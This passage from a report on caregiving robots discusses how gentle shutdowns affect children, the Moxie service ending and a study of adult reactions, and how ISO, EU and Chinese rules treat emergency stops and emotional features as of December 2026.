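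A gentle shutdown may have a drawback, even if a caregiving robot lets go of the child before folding up. The students who saw the slow fold rated the arm as more likeable, more intelligent and more alive, and in the iCat experiment people took longer to switch off a robot that seemed intelligent and agreeable. A robot that shuts down gently might therefore be harder to stop the next time. The students switched the arm off only once, after about two minutes, so nobody knows which effect would be stronger in a child who stops the robot every week. A plain movement to a familiar resting place, with no drooping head or closing eyes, seems a reasonable compromise.

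Children can also lose a robot altogether. Embodied Inc. sold Moxie, a small robot with the voice of a boy of about eight, to help children practise social and emotional skills. When the company abruptly ended the service, families posted videos of children sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend. Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown. It also offered OpenMoxie, a project to keep the robots working, but *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project came at the last minute and was too technical for many families.

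Yang and colleagues showed four of these videos to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering. Participants most often named the company, but they also blamed parents, developers, marketers and the government. They were almost evenly split on whether such a service should have to continue after a company closes. Supporters wanted the robot to keep its basic functions without the company's servers, while opponents mentioned business realities and the risk of unhealthy dependence. The researchers chose the clips because they showed distress, so the study doesn't show how many Moxie owners were upset. The participants were also reacting to other people's children.

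An emergency stop interrupts one task, and the child can see the robot again later. Embodied's decision was a stop imposed from outside the home that no family could reverse. If the robot had also lifted a disabled child out of bed every morning, she would have lost that care as well as a friend. A manufacturer should therefore have to plan for the end of the service, as it plans for how the robot finishes lifting a child, and give enough warning for someone else to take over. The stop controls should keep working without the company's servers for as long as the robot can move.

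The everyday stop should also look as little like Moxie's shutdown as possible. The robot can stay in the room with a light on, so the child sees that she has stopped the toothbrushing without shutting down the robot. That might make a child who is fond of the robot less afraid to use the control.

### What the rules required in December 2026

No current rule requires anything like the four levels. Several cover parts of the problem, and some of the most relevant are still drafts.

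The current edition of ISO 13482, the main international safety standard for robots that work close to people outside factories, dates from 2014. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in mid-2026. The draft sets safety requirements for physical contact between people and robots in private homes and businesses, but it doesn't cover medical uses. It could apply to a robot that washes a child at home, but might not apply to a hospital robot that does the same as part of treatment.

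In mid-2026, a committee was still reviewing the draft standard for balancing robots. According to ISO's project proposal, no existing ISO safety standard covered such machines in industry. The draft applies only to workplaces closed to the public, so it excludes household and medical robots. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. Makers of home humanoids can still borrow its methods for avoiding falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards were lagging behind the technology.

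In the European Union, the 2006 Machinery Directive applies until the new Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly note. The directive's clause on emergency stops fits caregiving robots well. Under it, a stop must not create additional risks, and the control should trigger protective movements where necessary, which could include lowering a child onto a bed. But machinery law excludes many household electrical appliances, so a manufacturer would first have to establish whether its robot counts as a machine or an appliance.

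*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, moves machinery to a different part of the EU's AI Act. According to Eurogip, a French organisation that follows European workplace safety, this exempts machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI, and manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the Act. The technical obligations include a "stop" button or something similar, so for robots that count as machinery, the details of the stop will depend mostly on machinery law.

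A robot meant for play may count as a toy. The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation came into force on 1 January 2026 but won't apply in full until 1 August 2030, according to PTAC, Latvia's consumer-protection authority. Until then, toys must meet the old directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The new regulation covers toys for children under 14 and adds cybersecurity rules for connected and AI toys, according to Cristal Standards' *EU published the regulation on the safety of toys* (2025). The European Parliament's summary says manufacturers should also consider risks to mental health from connected toys where appropriate. A robot like Moxie could well fall under these rules, but one that bathes children wouldn't, because it isn't a toy.

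China has come closest to writing rules specifically for caregiving robots. On 30 November, its science ministry issued ethical guidelines that call for manual intervention, so that people can suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Under the guidelines, developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities should also prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation.

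Two days later, the industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids in home care, eldercare, childcare and public services. Stan (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot ethics standard* that these robots would need a one-touch control to turn off their emotional mode, and that users would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance. The public has until 9 December to comment. How the confirmation rule would work for a caregiving robot depends largely on who counts as the user. If it is the parent who set up the robot, one confirmation could cover a year of baths, but if it is the child, the robot would have to ask her.
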